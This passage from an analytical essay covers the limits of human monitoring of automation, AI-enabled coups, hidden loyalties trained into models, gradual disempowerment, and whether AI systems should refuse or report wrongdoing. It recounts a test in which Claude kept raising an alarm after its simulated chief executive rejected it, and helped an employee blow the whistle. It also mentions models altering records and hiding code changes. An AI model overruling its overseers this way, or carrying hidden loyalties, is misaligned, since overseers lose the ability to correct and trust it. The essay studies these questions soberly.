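In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable, then ask the same operator to make sure that the automation works. The operator has to watch for something that almost never happens, which people cannot do attentively for more than about half an hour. The job therefore needs an automatic alarm, and Bainbridge asks who will notice when the alarm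 stops working. At Andover in 2019, an engineer noticed the problem in passing, after 34 minutes.

The half-hour limit comes from experiments that Norman Mackworth ran for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s to find out why radar operators missed submarines. Volunteers watched a pointer tick round a dial for two hours and reported when it occasionally jumped twice as far as usual. They missed about 16% of these longer jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

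People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, even when they aren't tired. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Someone monitoring a well-behaved AI agent encounters misbehavior far less often than one time in a hundred.

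Expertise only partly protects people from following a machine's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggested rating was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. The radiologists gave too much weight to the suggestions even though they were looking closely at every image.

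Bainbridge also predicted that operators would lose the skills they needed to judge the machine. A 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues found signs of a similar loss among doctors who used AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28% of patients before they began using it and in 22% afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload may account for part of the drop.

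The operator in the Tempe crash and the testers who approved dangerous commands fit the same pattern. But all this evidence is about people whose task is to check a machine. The operator who smells oil is doing other work at the time, moving around and handling the parts. It would be a mistake to infer from the experiments that such people notice nothing, or to assume that one person in front of a screen replaces twenty who used to work on the floor. Safeguards that nobody lists usually go unmeasured, and nobody seems to have measured how much the twenty noticed.

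As a partial remedy, airport software inserts fake images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags, so that screeners see more weapons and supervisors can measure how many they miss. A company could do the same for the people and models that monitor its AI agents by planting transcripts with known misbehaviour. If Anthropic had put a few dozen of these among the records it meant to search, their absence from the results might have revealed the missing set of records earlier.

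### Institutions that depend on people who can say no

Someone who notices wrongdoing by an employer or a government can report it, leak it or stop working. Governments and companies have always depended on many people who could do this, and sometimes it has mattered a great deal.

In March 1920, rebel officers occupied the government quarter in Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, as chancellor. Senior civil servants ignored his instructions, the central bank refused to hand over money, and the trade unions called a general strike. Kapp gave up after four days. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, commanders of elite KGB units declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed on its third day. Both attempts had other weaknesses, but in each case the plotters controlled government buildings and still could not get the people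 they needed to cooperate.

Those events happened. What follows from them for AI is a forecast, and two works from 2025 make it in different ways.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, needs no plotters. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and buy things, and partly because nothing works without their labour.
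2. AI will become able to do nearly all of that labour, including the thinking.
3. Companies and states that keep people in these roles will fall behind those that don't, so the replacement will continue even if many people dislike it.
4. An institution that no longer needs people has less reason to serve them. Votes and purchases lose force too, since people without wages buy less.
5. Influence lost in one area speeds up the loss in others, for example when companies use their wealth to shape laws and opinion.

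The result could be a permanent loss of human influence without any AI rebelling and without anyone having intended it.

The argument depends most on its fourth step. Oil states are the closest real comparison, because a government funded by oil can do without much of its citizens' work and taxes. Many political scientists have found that such states tend to be less democratic. But Haber and Menaldo (2011), who followed countries over long periods instead of comparing them at one moment, found no sign that oil made them more authoritarian. Pensioners are also a difficult case for the argument, because most of them no longer work, yet democratic governments still take great care not to offend them. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners' votes count because working people staff the courts, the polling stations and the police. If so, who does those particular jobs matters more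 than whether people in general have work.

Anyone who wanted to seize power has needed soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, or at least to keep quiet. If AI systems can do this work, a leader needs to persuade fewer people. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three dangers: AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with a hidden loyalty that a developer or insider has trained into them, and a small group having sole use of AI much more capable than anyone else's. They argue that under those conditions a handful of people could take over even an established democracy.

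The chance that someone reveals a plot in time depends heavily on how many people know of it. If each of *n* people who know has a 0.5% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

| People who have to know | Chance that someone reveals the plot |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

The protection in this example comes from having many people involved and no way of knowing which of them will talk, even though none of them is particularly brave. Replacing 990 of the 1,000 people with software removes nearly all of that protection, even if the ten who remain are no more loyal than before.

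Fear and shared loyalties affect everyone at once, so real people don't decide independently, and the true figures would rise more slowly. Copies of one AI model are much more alike than people are. If a model goes along with an order in one place, it will probably do so everywhere, and a thousand copies then give little more protection than one. But if the model refuses, it may refuse everywhere, and whoever gave the order then can't replace it with a more compliant copy.

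### Reasons to doubt the argument

Relying on people to refuse orders may not be much of a safeguard, because people often do as they are told. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Army, refused to lead it against the demonstrators in Beijing. He went to prison, and the army marched under other officers. In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, 26 of 40 volunteers gave what they believed were maximum-strength electric shocks because an experimenter told them to continue.

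Milgram also tried a version in which two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to go on. Only 4 of 40 participants then went to the maximum shock. Refusal seems to spread when people can see it, which makes it more valuable in a crowd than Xu's experience alone would suggest. The last few people left in an automated organisation may therefore be less likely to refuse than they were when they had more colleagues.

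A more difficult objection is that people who can refuse bad orders also refuse good ones. The Kapp Putsch began when a naval brigade refused to disband, and most army commanders were unwilling to use force against it. Disobedient soldiers had therefore helped create the crisis from which the civil servants' refusal saved the republic. Officials who have the discretion to help someone can also demand a bribe for it. In a large randomised trial in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, less money went missing when the state paid welfare through biometric cards, and the poor did not lose access to the programme.

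Australia's automated debt scheme, known as Robodebt, had the opposite result. From 2015 the government calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income, and it cut out much of the checking that staff had previously done. It later had to refund or cancel hundreds of thousands of debts. Some of the staff in India had been taking a share, whereas staff in Australia had been catching mistakes. Both probably happen in most offices, so a government would have to find out what the staff in an office are doing before it automates their work.

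Laws could provide some of the protection that now comes from people refusing orders. Courts can void an order, auditors can trace money, and a legislature can require several signatures for dangerous decisions. But court rulings depend on officials to carry them out. If AI systems do that work and obey the person the court ruled against, the ruling may change nothing. The law can replace refusal more easily in an ordinary office than in the police or the army, where Davidson and colleagues see the greatest danger.

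### Building refusal and reporting into AI systems

AI systems themselves might also refuse. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems not to help with coups, auditors to look for hidden loyalties, and several independent parties to share access to the most capable systems. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents, especially those working for governments, should refuse illegal orders as a conscientious official would. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that an illegitimate seizure of power would need, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks.

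A model's refusals are a safeguard against misuse by users, but a much weaker one against whoever controls its training. A general who wants a different answer from an officer has to find another officer, but a developer can retrain the model, possibly in days and without anyone outside knowing. A promise that a model will refuse is therefore only as reliable as outsiders' ability to check what the model has learned, and a model with a well-hidden loyalty might pass that check.

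Reporting is more contentious than refusing. Anthropic's new classifier reports too, but only on set triggers and to people inside the company. Whether a model should decide for itself that something is wrong and tell someone is a harder question. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a test that put Claude in an invented scenario where Anthropic was about to launch a model that appeared to have failed a safety test. Claude raised the problem, and a simulated Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reviewed the evidence and rejected the warning. Claude kept raising the alarm after he told it to stop, and helped an employee blow the whistle.

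Researchers built the scenario to produce a conflict, so it is poor evidence of how often Claude would do this at work. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism also asks what incentives a company has to publicise such tests. But the result does show that the behaviour is hard to classify, since someone worried about coups may see an employee with a conscience where someone worried about control sees a machine that overruled the head of the company responsible for it. In its case studies of misbehaving models, Anthropic counts coaching a person to act on the model's behalf as a failure, alongside altering records and hiding a code change.

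Even an accurate model would produce mostly false reports if it reported to the authorities on its own judgment. Suppose it handles ten million conversations, of which 100 involve a serious crime. It flags all 100, but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. That makes about 10,000 false accusations, so 99 of every 100 reports would concern innocent people. The police might then receive more tips like the Philadelphia one, although that model was filling in a form, not reporting a suspicion. Someone could also get a rival reported by planting forged evidence where a model will read it.

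Anthropic's constitution accepts that unauthorised whistleblowing by an AI could in principle be justified, but asks Claude to rule it out for now, because Anthropic thinks Claude's judgment is not yet good enough and society has no arrangements for receiving such reports. Claude may still object openly and stop work, but may not resort to sabotage or secret messages. This gives up some protection, since a crime can continue after Claude declines to take part, and whoever wanted its help can turn to a model that will comply.

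A compromise would be a designated channel through which the model could pass its concern to a named person whose job is to examine it and decide whether to go further. This reviewer could filter out most false alarms if there were few enough to read, but the experiments on rare events cast doubt on whether that would work above a certain volume. The reviewer would also have to be independent of whoever the report is about. In the simulated case, the warning had already reached the top of the company, so another internal channel would probably have led back to the person who had rejected it.
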